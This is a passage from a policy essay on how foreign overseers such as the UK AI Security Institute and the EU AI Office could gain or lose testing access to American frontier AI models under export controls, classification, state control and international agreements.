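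Finally, a developer can leave the European market. The Commission could still pursue it for breaches it committed while selling there, and would keep any information it had already collected. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU who keeps the model's technical documentation available for ten years after release. The AI Office would therefore have some information about models already sold in Europe, but could not inspect models the developer released elsewhere after leaving. It would also lose the use of its strongest sanction, which is removing a model from the market.

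### Contradictory orders from Brussels and Washington

A developer faces a harder choice if it stays in Europe, the AI Office demands access to a model, and the US Commerce Department refuses to license that access. If the developer had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, to take an illustrative figure, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million (0.03 × €20 billion).

The American fines are small by comparison, so a developer considering only the fines would have more reason to comply with the European Union. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum criminal fine for a wilful violation is $1 million. The civil penalty is $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher, but an unpaid inspection has little transaction value. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, prosecutors would need to prove about 600 wilful violations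 for the criminal fines to match the European one.

An individual who wilfully violates the American statute can go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum that the McMahon Act set for helping an ally. The Commerce Department can also bar the company from exporting controlled goods and technology. Under the AI Act, the company risks fines and the loss of its European sales, but nobody risks prison. An American executive who received conflicting orders from Washington and Brussels would almost certainly obey Washington.

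The American order would also take effect sooner than a European fine. Commerce's June letter bound Anthropic as soon as it arrived, whereas the Commission must send a developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before fining it. The Commission can order interim measures faster, including keeping a model off the market, but those would not give its inspectors access.

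The legal conflict also depends on what kind of access the Commission requests. American law is less clear about remote testing than about weights, so the AI Office could avoid some of the conflict by testing models through an interface, though it would learn less. Sending inspectors to California would not help, because of the deemed export rule. That rule is also a problem for a Hungarian proposal, which Martino Lena mentions, to place EU safety teams inside the developers.

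Courts have dealt with comparable conflicts for decades, though not over an AI model, and they rarely accept a foreign prohibition as a complete defence. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), an American court had ordered a Swiss company to produce bank records that Swiss law forbade it to disclose. The US Supreme Court held that Swiss law did not cancel the order, but that the company should not have its case dismissed for failing to comply, because it had tried in good faith. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the same court held that a French law against disclosure did not stop American judges from ordering French companies to produce evidence, and told judges to weigh the interests of both states. The EU could fairly cite these rulings if the United States objected that its secrecy laws barred a company from complying with an EU inspection.

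European courts first ask whether the two laws conflict. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American exporters accused of price-fixing invoked a US statute that exempted export cartels from American competition law. The European Court of Justice ruled that the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them, so the companies could have obeyed both laws. The conflict was more direct in *Bank Melli Iran* (2021). A German telecoms company had cut off an Iranian bank, apparently to comply with American sanctions, although an EU regulation prohibited such compliance. The court upheld the prohibition but required national judges to weigh it against the economic losses the company might suffer.

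A developer would thus have a good case for a lower fine, or for none, if it had applied for an American licence, been refused and told the Commission so. Its case would be much weaker if it had only received a request like the one the White House made in September 2026. A request leaves the developer free to comply with European law, so a court following *Wood Pulp* would probably find no true conflict. The main advantage of the EU's statute over Britain's voluntary agreement is that American officials might have to issue a formal order to stop an inspection of a model on sale in Europe. The developer could challenge that order, and European governments could protest against it.

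### Whether the size of the market keeps the right alive

Defenders of the Act reply that no developer can afford to lose Europe. Suppose the developer in the example earns a fifth of its €20 billion annual revenue in the EU. Leaving would cost it €4 billion a year, so it would rather admit inspectors, or even pay the maximum fine of €600 million. The Commission has also shown that it will fine large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, according to etailment.

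The threat of lost European sales works well against a developer that dislikes inspection or has received only an informal US request to refuse it. It works only indirectly against a formal US order, because European revenue does not protect an executive from prosecution. The threat would have to persuade the US government to license the inspection, and in June 2026 the US government accepted such losses for 18 days.

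The Commission would also have to be willing to lose access to the model. Some of the harm from a recall would fall on European companies, hospitals, and the defenders who use frontier models to find flaws in their software. The Commission had just spent five months trying to obtain Mythos for its own cybersecurity agency, so a threat to ban the next such model would be hard to believe.

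## What happens to foreign overseers if frontier work is classified or run by the state

The threat of losing European customers works only on a developer that has a model to sell and is free to sell it. By December 2026 the United States had not classified frontier AI research in general or taken ownership of a frontier developer, so there is no direct evidence of how either step would affect foreign testers. But American secrecy rules are old and detailed, and the Pentagon spent most of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic over who sets the limits on a model. Both give some idea of what foreign governments could expect.

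### What classification would change in practice

If the US government classified a new model's weights, its training methods and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, UK AISI's staff would first need security clearances. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, but it accepts the clearances that close allies give their own officials. The institute could probably get some testers cleared, though it might have to exclude staff who hold other nationalities or came to Britain recently.

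A foreign tester with a security clearance still could not read everything, because American officials mark each classified document to show who may see it. The marking NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", excludes every foreigner regardless of clearance. "REL TO USA, GBR" permits release to Britain but to no other foreign country. The agency that produces the information chooses the marking. An official is likely to get into more trouble for sharing too much than too little, so Britain could lose access to a report even if nobody had decided to exclude Britain.

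Testers can now reach a model over the internet from London, but classified material has to stay on approved networks and in approved rooms. The institute would also have to send people to the United States or use a secure British site that Washington accepted. Interviews with the developer's staff would probably suffer most, because engineers can't easily check whether everything they know is classified before they answer a question, as they can with a marked document.

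In the extreme case, the developer could not admit that the model existed. The United States runs some defence projects, called unacknowledged special access programmes, whose existence is secret. If a developer trained a model inside one, UK AISI would not know to ask for it. UK AISI would still receive the commercial models on time, so its record of access would not show that a model was missing.

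Commercial secrecy already limits what foreign governments can see. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that the dangers of models that developers keep for internal use are invisible to policymakers and outside auditors. Foreign governments would therefore be losing only a partial view. But employees who warn outsiders about a commercial model risk losing their jobs and perhaps being sued, and classification would add the risk of prison.

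Washington could also classify the test results while leaving the model on sale. It began doing this in 2026 with the NSA's secret cyber benchmark. UK AISI can still test a commercial model, but it can't compare its findings with the American ones or learn what the NSA thinks UK AISI missed. This kind of classification is by far the most likely because it doesn't reduce the host's sales or require a new law.

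### Whether the government could classify AI research

Under the main American rules on classification, set by a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or commissioned it. That covers the NSA's test results and any model that a developer builds under a secret defence contract, but not a training method that OpenAI or Anthropic invents with its own money. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on a private patent application, but a developer can avoid that by not applying for a patent.

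*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a broader scheme, in which agencies could classify whole categories of AI research even when the work takes place outside government. It uses the Atomic Energy Act's category of restricted data as a precedent. It concludes that the executive could not create such a scheme without a new statute, because under the major questions doctrine in American courts, Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance.

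The statute would then have to satisfy the First Amendment, because a rule that stops people from publishing is a prior restraint. According to Mark and Scher, courts presume that a classic prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper on more efficient training would rarely pose such a threat. University research has the strongest protection, and commercial research probably has some. There is little case law on software. In the 1990s a district court accepted that an encryption program was speech and that its author could challenge the licensing rules that kept him from publishing it, but the litigation ended without a binding precedent.

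These protections would not help foreign overseers much. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably let the government require a licence to release a model or offer it through an interface. An overseer needs the weights or the running model, because it can learn little about whether a particular model is dangerous from published research, which the Constitution protects best. UK AISI could not bring a free-speech case itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A developer would have to sue over its own right to share information, and Anthropic chose not to sue over the June export order.

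Mark and Scher also concede that emergency powers might be enough to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, which is when foreign governments would most want to know what a model can do.

### How contracts gave the Pentagon leverage over Anthropic

A state can control much of what a developer does without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this "soft nationalization" was already under way in the United States by June 2026. It predicts that a government will first ask for information about new models, then seek a say over particular releases, and then tie the models into classified work. The government would consider seizing a developer only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. At each step, a foreign overseer would need to know who can still grant it access.

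When the state buys AI under contract, the developer still makes most of the decision about foreign access. If Anthropic sells a model to both the Pentagon and the public, it can still invite UK AISI to test the public version. Only the US government can realistically give foreigners access to a version for classified use, such as Claude Gov. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a contract can also give the state leverage over a developer's other decisions.

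Anthropic's military contract ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei on 24 February. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported his ultimatum that if Anthropic did not agree by Friday, the Pentagon might declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to take what it wanted. Anthropic refused. By the end of the week, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act and announced a supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban.

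Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the resulting designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the first designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her decision that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing the government's critics. She also observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not suggest that it really feared sabotage.

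On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the statute behind the second designation covers the same risk from "any person". The appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It cited one agency where Claude had turned down researchers' requests, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

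The case was still open at the end of November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration had asked the full court not to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

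Neither designation concerned UK AISI, but the appeals court's reasoning could affect it. The statute's definition of a supply-chain risk includes the extraction of data by any person. Officials could argue that foreign testers with deep access to a Pentagon supplier's model create such a risk. No official is publicly known to have made this argument, and a court might reject it. Still, a developer that depends on defence contracts might give foreign institutes less access rather than find out whether the argument would succeed.

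The dispute also shows that the United States was far from commanding its developers. Anthropic kept its two limits, won one of its two cases and remained in business. One part of the government had declared the company a risk, but the Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was meanwhile using Anthropic's best model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with company engineers working inside the agency.

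### Review, compulsion and ownership

Review before release can leave the developer free to give foreign evaluators access, depending on who makes the final decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses one proposal for mandatory American testing in which the evaluator could not block a release and the developer could proceed once a deadline passed. Under that proposal, the developer could invite UK AISI at any time. If the law instead required permission to share the model with anyone, officials would have to approve each foreign tester. The United States was somewhere between the two in late 2026. Its framework was unpublished and formally voluntary, but the government had asked developers to delay allies' access.

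In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to demand the power to grant or refuse permission. Developers can say only that a jailbreak or theft is unlikely, and he thinks no intelligence official will find this good enough. A foreign institute has the same problem, because it can promise only that a leak is unlikely, however carefully it vets its staff.

Compulsion under the Defense Production Act would go further. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Hegseth instead threatened to use it to change what a company allowed its model to do. The law firm Jones Walker calls the threat "likely the most expansive act of government AI regulation in United States history". Rozenshtein thought that its legality depended on what the Pentagon demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side. An order to retrain Claude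 without its limits would be much harder to defend than an order to serve the Pentagon before other customers, which would be close to the Act's ordinary use.

Under such an order, the developer could still let foreign testers use its commercial model, but the military would be running a different version without some of the safeguards the testers had examined. UK AISI might accurately report how reliably Claude refuses dangerous requests, but its report would not cover the version that most worried other governments. The developer would need the Pentagon's agreement to show them that version.

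A government stake in an AI company may give the state less control than compulsion would. President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested a 5% stake for American sovereign funds. With ordinary shares, 5% carries one vote in twenty, so the company's managers would still decide whether to admit foreign testers.

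When a state owns shares in an AI company, the rights attached to them matter more than their number. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes some proposals to give the public non-voting shares, which provide income but no say in the company's decisions, and others to give governments a "golden share" with a veto when public safety is at risk. If that veto covered foreign access, the state could exclude UK AISI while owning only one share.

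If the state owned the company outright, only the government could grant foreign overseers access. UK AISI's agreements with the company would be of little use, since they are not legally binding even on the company, and the EU's inspection powers would no longer cover any model that the state kept off the European market. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, October 2026) argues for public ownership on the ground that oligarchs should not control what it calls a weapon of mass destruction. Its concern is who holds power inside the United States, and an owner accountable to American voters would have no particular duty to inform British or Indian voters.

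State ownership of frontier developers looked unlikely in 2026. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but interprets this as contingency planning. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly, and several developers are closely tied to much larger businesses. These obstacles matter in ordinary politics, but if officials came to believe that one company was about to build a decisive weapon or lose control of its models, they would probably find the money and the legal authority. A takeover therefore becomes more likely as the danger grows, which is what the general argument about oversight access predicts.

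### What the Super Intelligence Force adds

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, moved AI policy closer to the security agencies but did not take over any development. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it is a task force, not a research laboratory. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In September, Michael publicly insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk despite Lin's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

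The Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force will also review how agencies learn of hacks and other failures, and how they could respond better with their existing powers. Those powers include export controls and the Defense Production Act, so the Force could recommend tighter control without asking Congress for anything.

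AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces Trump's announcement, which lists the groups the Force will deal with, including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The list does not include allied governments. This omission may mean little, since the announcement was a social media post and a Director of National Intelligence regularly works with allied agencies. But Clayton described the Force's purpose as keeping the United States ahead, and said that "the risk of not being first is high". On that view, a foreign test that delays a release is a disadvantage, even if an ally runs it.

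According to the National Law Review, a memorandum of 13 October set up a second body, a Department of Justice task force, to coordinate AI cases, protect American leadership "against compromise" and act against misuse by foreign states and criminals. The task force does not target allied testers who work with a developer's consent. But it means that the FBI and the department's National Security Division will handle more AI matters, and both see foreign access mainly as a danger.

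### China

Foreign governments have little oversight access to lose in China. None is publicly known to have an agreement with a Chinese developer like Britain's with Google DeepMind. They learn about Chinese models mainly by testing the open ones.

The Cairo Review describes Beijing's approach as "state steering", in which officials can direct mostly private developers through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power. With these tools, Beijing has less need to own a developer than Washington might, and a takeover could drive away the researchers it depends on. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved in military industry, while American ones were already working with the Pentagon and the NSA.

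It expects tighter control if, for example, a crisis broke out over Taiwan or one company became indispensable and resisted guidance. The first measures would probably include mandatory government access and limits on the use of Chinese models overseas. Beijing could also tell developers to stop publishing weights, without breaking a promise to any foreign tester. Other governments would then keep the old models but learn nothing about the new ones.

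American secrecy could make that more likely. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington would not let a company's safety commitments constrain it. Each government also tends to see the other's controls as militarisation. Beijing also has a reason to keep its models open. When Washington restricts American models, foreign customers have more reason to adopt Chinese ones, which they value partly because no government can switch them off.

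### The case for a state project

A government running a frontier AI project could in principle tell allies more than a company can. When a developer hands sensitive material to a foreign institute, it relies on a contract and the institute's security. Governments have vetting, protected networks, criminal penalties and long experience of sharing secrets with each other. In March 1946, the United States and Britain signed a secret agreement to exchange signals intelligence. Congress ended their atomic partnership months later with the McMahon Act, but the intelligence partnership grew and is still in force. Secrecy probably made it possible for the two governments to share this intelligence.

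The security argument for moving frontier work under state protection is also serious. War on the Rocks (2025) compares laboratories working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) to private nuclear facilities, and argues that disclosure rules do nothing to stop Chinese espionage or sabotage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had yet reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Stolen weights would be worse for Britain than a missed test, because a hostile state could run them without safeguards.

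Secrecy has sometimes worked. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would make an excellent moderator for a nuclear reactor, as Mark and Scher recount. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water. This example supports hiding results from an enemy, but it is little evidence on whether to hide them from an ally.

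A host state that has excluded most of its own researchers from a project has a stronger case for excluding allied testers too, because each tester then adds more to the chance of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each person inside the project has an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a serious leak. With 2,000 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 86.5% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰), and adding 20 foreign testers raises it only to 86.7%. With 100 people, the chance is 9.5%, and the same 20 testers raise it to 11.3%, an increase of nearly a fifth.

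But the calculation assumes that testers have the same access as staff. Testers who query a model in a supervised room, on the host's equipment, cannot take the weights. They may learn about weaknesses in the safeguards, but that is a smaller loss. So although the risk of theft is a good reason not to give foreigners a copy of the model, it is a much weaker reason to stop them from testing it.

Belfield proposes that the United States include its allies from the start and carry out the largest training runs with them, in a public-private partnership at heavily protected sites. They would first agree on a pilot project, increase investment if it worked, bring the remaining frontier projects into it and eventually negotiate with adversaries. Members would get access to advanced chips, which they could not easily get elsewhere. He argues that such a project could be safer, more secure, more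 legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. Philip Zelikow and co-authors make a related proposal in a Hoover Institution paper, for a "coalition security enterprise" whose first task would be to assess threats from AI.

Founding membership appeals to overseers because it might put their staff inside the project from its first day. Those staff would know which models existed and would not have to ask a foreign company for a few days' access to a finished product. A government that has paid for part of the computing power also has more leverage than one that offers only good testers.

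Belfield's main assumption is that training will become too expensive for almost any company. He acknowledges that the proposal would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power. American developers were still raising their own money in 2026, so Washington had no financial need for partners. The project would also require the United States to share control of the technology when its officials said their aim was to stay first.

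### What a cleared ally could do with what it learned

Suppose British officials with the right clearances learn in a secure American facility that a secret model can break into hospital networks. They could tell ministers, and the National Cyber Security Centre could quietly strengthen British systems. A government with no access would miss this benefit.

The officials could do little else without American consent. Agreements on shared secrets normally forbid the recipient to pass them to another country, so they could not warn France. They also could not tell hospitals why the repairs were urgent. UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could not publish these, so other researchers could not check them. MPs already had trouble getting answers from the institute about commercial models, and ministers could properly refuse to say whether Britain had even tested a classified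 one.

British ministers would also find it hard to act publicly on the secret. If they opposed the model's use or restricted the company that built it, they might reveal what they knew, and the United States could respond by sharing less. A cleared overseer therefore has a reason to stay silent even where the rules would let it speak.

The British government also could not be sure that it had seen the important models. The 1946 intelligence agreement promised broad exchange but allowed either side to exclude particular subjects. An American project could show British testers four models and withhold a fifth. Even excellent reports on the four might then leave the British government feeling safer than it should. Staff working inside a joint project would be harder to mislead than visitors, but a host can run a separate national project alongside it.

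Membership would create its own problems. A government that had put billions into a partnership would share the embarrassment if its testers found the model unsafe, so it might be a less independent judge than UK AISI, which has no stake in the developers it tests. Most countries would not be members, and an allied project would be as closed to them as an American one. A member could also lose its place. Washington removed Turkey from the US-led F-35 fighter programme in 2019, after years of partnership, for buying a Russian air defence system.

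## Forms in which access could be promised, and how each can be revoked

American allies began asking for guaranteed access within three days of Lutnick's order against Anthropic. Several delegations sought an exemption at the G7 summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, but left without one. Even if they had received a promise, its value would have depended on its legal form, which determines who can end it and how fast.

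### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

Delegates from several countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner on 15 June. The Financial Times first reported the talks, and three unnamed diplomats confirmed them to Reuters. The Reuters report, which The Straits Times carried as *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, did not establish who first proposed the idea.

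The partners could have been countries or companies. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, adds that their number would be limited and that they would be exempt from the ban on foreign users. They would have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences, so the scheme concerned access for use. The European Union wanted access to Mythos so that it could study the model's implications, which is closer to oversight, but none of the three diplomats mentioned testing rights as part of the scheme.

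The summit produced no agreement on access. In a joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Japan Today reported that President Macron expected progress "in coming weeks" and argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment.

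Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners", but for American organisations. Four days later he lifted the order altogether, without promising anything. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access. By early July an EU delegation was in the United States to work out the scope of a regular dialogue on technology, which both sides expected to cover frontier models. In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain and Japan, signed a declaration on AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists its working groups, none of which deals specifically with access to models.

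*G7 Proposes AI Trusted Partner Tier* (Shah, 2026), an article on a consultant's website, describes a firmer American refusal. It claims that France, Germany, Japan and Britain introduced a draft proposal and that the US delegation blocked any binding guarantee, insisting on separate talks with each country. This is plausible but unproven. Reuters reported neither a draft nor a refusal, and the article is poor evidence. Shah attributes the June order to a "Great American AI Act", although Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. He also wrote on 5 July as if allied companies were still waiting for Fable 5, which had returned worldwide four days earlier.

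### What a guarantee would contain

Woodward and Rogoyski make the most detailed proposal for such a guarantee. They want governments to negotiate standing assurances like those they already use for supplies of energy and defence equipment. The host would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before acting, exempt them from the restriction, and provide remedies if it broke these commitments. Woodward and Rogoyski would write these terms into the packages of chips, cloud services and models that the United States sells abroad.

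They wrote mainly about use access, since their subject is how countries defend their networks. Published criteria and advance consultation would help an overseer as much as a customer. Even a week's warning in June would have given UK AISI time to finish any tests it still had running. The exemption would need different wording, because restoring only the access that ordinary customers have would not give allies the version without safeguards.

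Remedies are harder still to adapt to oversight. A company that loses access to a model can claim money or switch to another supplier, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise every country to keep an open model on its own computers as a fallback. But a government can't use compensation to find out whether a model is dangerous, or learn about an American closed model by testing a Chinese open one. A more useful remedy would be a right to see the host's own test results, or a delay to the model's launch in the ally's market until the ally's testers had finished.

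Woodward and Rogoyski themselves doubt that assurances are ever fully credible, and they cite satellite navigation as an example. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Building a European alternative would be far more expensive in AI, and it would not help an overseer, because a European model would not show what the American ones can do.

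### Pledges and contracts from developers

A developer's pledge is the easiest promise to obtain. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn about models kept for internal use, which a tester in London who waits for releases would miss. But Anthropic could probably satisfy the pledge with Americans alone. Eleven days before the pledge, it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. And under an order like the one in June, a British evaluator working in San Francisco would need an export licence.

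Several developers made a broader pledge in Paris on 9 November, in a declaration also signed by nine governments, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that had agreed with Washington to show new models to American agencies first could cite that agreement as an existing arrangement and refuse access to the British without breaking the Paris pledge.

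Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the declaration. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration is weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that it is also unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

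A developer can drop a pledge of this kind in a day, and its government can get it to do so just by asking. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind has no more legal force than such a pledge. When Washington reversed its September request, The Straits Times described American developers as being allowed to give Britain early access, but the reversal did not require them to.

A government could instead sign a binding contract that set the dates, the model version and a payment for failure to deliver. It could sue a developer that changed its mind. It would probably lose if an American order had made the tests illegal, because English courts will not usually enforce an act that is unlawful in the place where the contract requires it. In *Ralli Brothers* (1920), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce payment in Barcelona of a shipping charge above the maximum that Spanish law allowed. But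 a White House request does not make anything unlawful. A contract would therefore have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason in September to ask officials for a formal order, which they might not have wanted to issue.

### The US–UK technology deal

A memorandum between governments at least involves the party that controls access. Britain obtained one covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy in September 2025, when Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the AI part was to strengthen the partnership between UK AISI and its American counterpart. The two institutes would share measurement methods, exchange staff and "improve understanding of the most advanced models". These terms do not give British testers a right to receive a model.

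The memorandum was deliberately given little legal force. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* calls the two governments "Participants", the usual term in documents meant to be non-binding, where a treaty would use "Parties". TechInformed reports that the memorandum creates no legal obligations and that either side can end it with 180 days' written notice, unless the two agree on another date.

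Those 180 days gave Britain no protection. The memorandum was to take effect only after "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, so the United States could suspend the memorandum without serving notice. It did so in December, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced that work would resume once Britain had made enough progress on trade. The dispute was about trade rather than AI. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reports that British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials. Liberal.gr's *Financial Times* adds that Britain had agreed to admit 13,000 tonnes of American beef a year without tariffs but had not accepted American food standards.

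Work on the US-UK tech deal restarted tentatively in February 2026, with a focus on nuclear projects, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not immediately verify (CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). The AI and quantum parts were not moving, according to a summary of the same report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (*СМИ*, 2026). In late October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still called the revival partial. The two governments remained at odds over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

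British testers may have lost little from the suspension. UK AISI and its American counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the AI part was apparently still stalled, so the institutes could evidently cooperate without it. The memorandum therefore looks unnecessary as well as weak. The more serious problem for an ally is that putting oversight in the same package as trade exposes it to trade disputes. If the deal had included a promise of model access, Britain would have lost that promise because of a disagreement over food standards.

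### An exemption in the export rules

A standing exemption would be a published rule letting named foreign institutes receive or test a controlled model without applying for a licence. The US Commerce Department already grants such exemptions. In April 2024 it removed most of its remaining licence requirements on exports to Australia and Britain to support the AUKUS defence partnership. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given eighteen close allies preferential access, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

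For an overseer, the exemption's great advantage over a memorandum is that it would apply automatically. Once its lawyers had read the exemption, a developer could send the model to London without asking anyone for approval. The exemption would also settle, for those institutes at least, whether remote testing counts as an export.

The Commerce Department could withdraw the exemption just as easily. Its regulations make every licence exception subject to revision, suspension or revocation "without notice", and the 2018 Act frees the department from the usual duty to consult the public before changing a rule. The exemption would also have to cover licence requirements that Commerce imposes by private letter. Otherwise, officials could leave the published rule intact and write to the developer, as they did in June.

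Canada, one of the closest allies of the United States, has experienced a revocation of this kind. It had long been exempt from American licensing for many military goods, under separate State Department rules. In April 1999 the department cut the exemption back sharply because it feared that goods were reaching other countries through Canada. Ottawa tightened its own controls, and Washington restored most of the exemption about two years later, in 2001.

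A lawsuit would be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge American agencies in court. A developer could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. UK AISI would first have to persuade a court that a foreign government body could bring the case.

### An act of Congress

If Congress wrote the exemption into statute, neither Commerce nor the president could repeal it. The law might bar the government from requiring a licence for safety testing by the official institutes of listed allies. Revoking it would require another act of Congress, usually after months of public argument in which the ally could lobby. This would give the ally some protection, but Congress can act quickly. Truman signed the McMahon Act only two months after the Senate passed it.

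If a statute required access, the president would still keep some control over it without a new law. Congress often lets the president waive such requirements if he finds that national security demands it, and a law on frontier AI would be unlikely to pass without a waiver clause. If the waiver were broad, the promise would last only as long as the president wanted it to.

A statute would give an ally more protection against the strategic-asset controls of 2026 than against a secret government project. Export controls rest on powers that Congress gave to the executive and can limit, so a statute could prevent Commerce from using export licensing to deny British testers access to a commercial model. But presidents claim that their power to control secrets comes directly from the Constitution, and the Supreme Court endorsed much of that claim in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A president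 who classified the model's test results might therefore argue that Congress could not force him to hand them over.

A developer could sue if officials ignored the statute, and Congress could expressly give foreign institutes the same right. The outcome might depend on how fast a court acted. On 9 March 2026, Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, on 26 March but did not find the designation unlawful until August. UK AISI would need a temporary order at least as quickly, because by the end of a five-month case the model would be on sale and its successor in training.

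Congress cannot repeal a foreign statute such as the EU's AI Act, though Washington can still keep a model out of that Act's reach.

### How the United States leaves a treaty

A treaty is the most solemn promise one state can make to another, and the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve it. Presidents more often use executive agreements, which they can make alone or with the approval of simple majorities in Congress. Since 1972 the Case–Zablocki Act has required the executive to report binding agreements to Congress, so a president could no longer lawfully hide a promise from Congress the way Roosevelt hid the one he made at Hyde Park.

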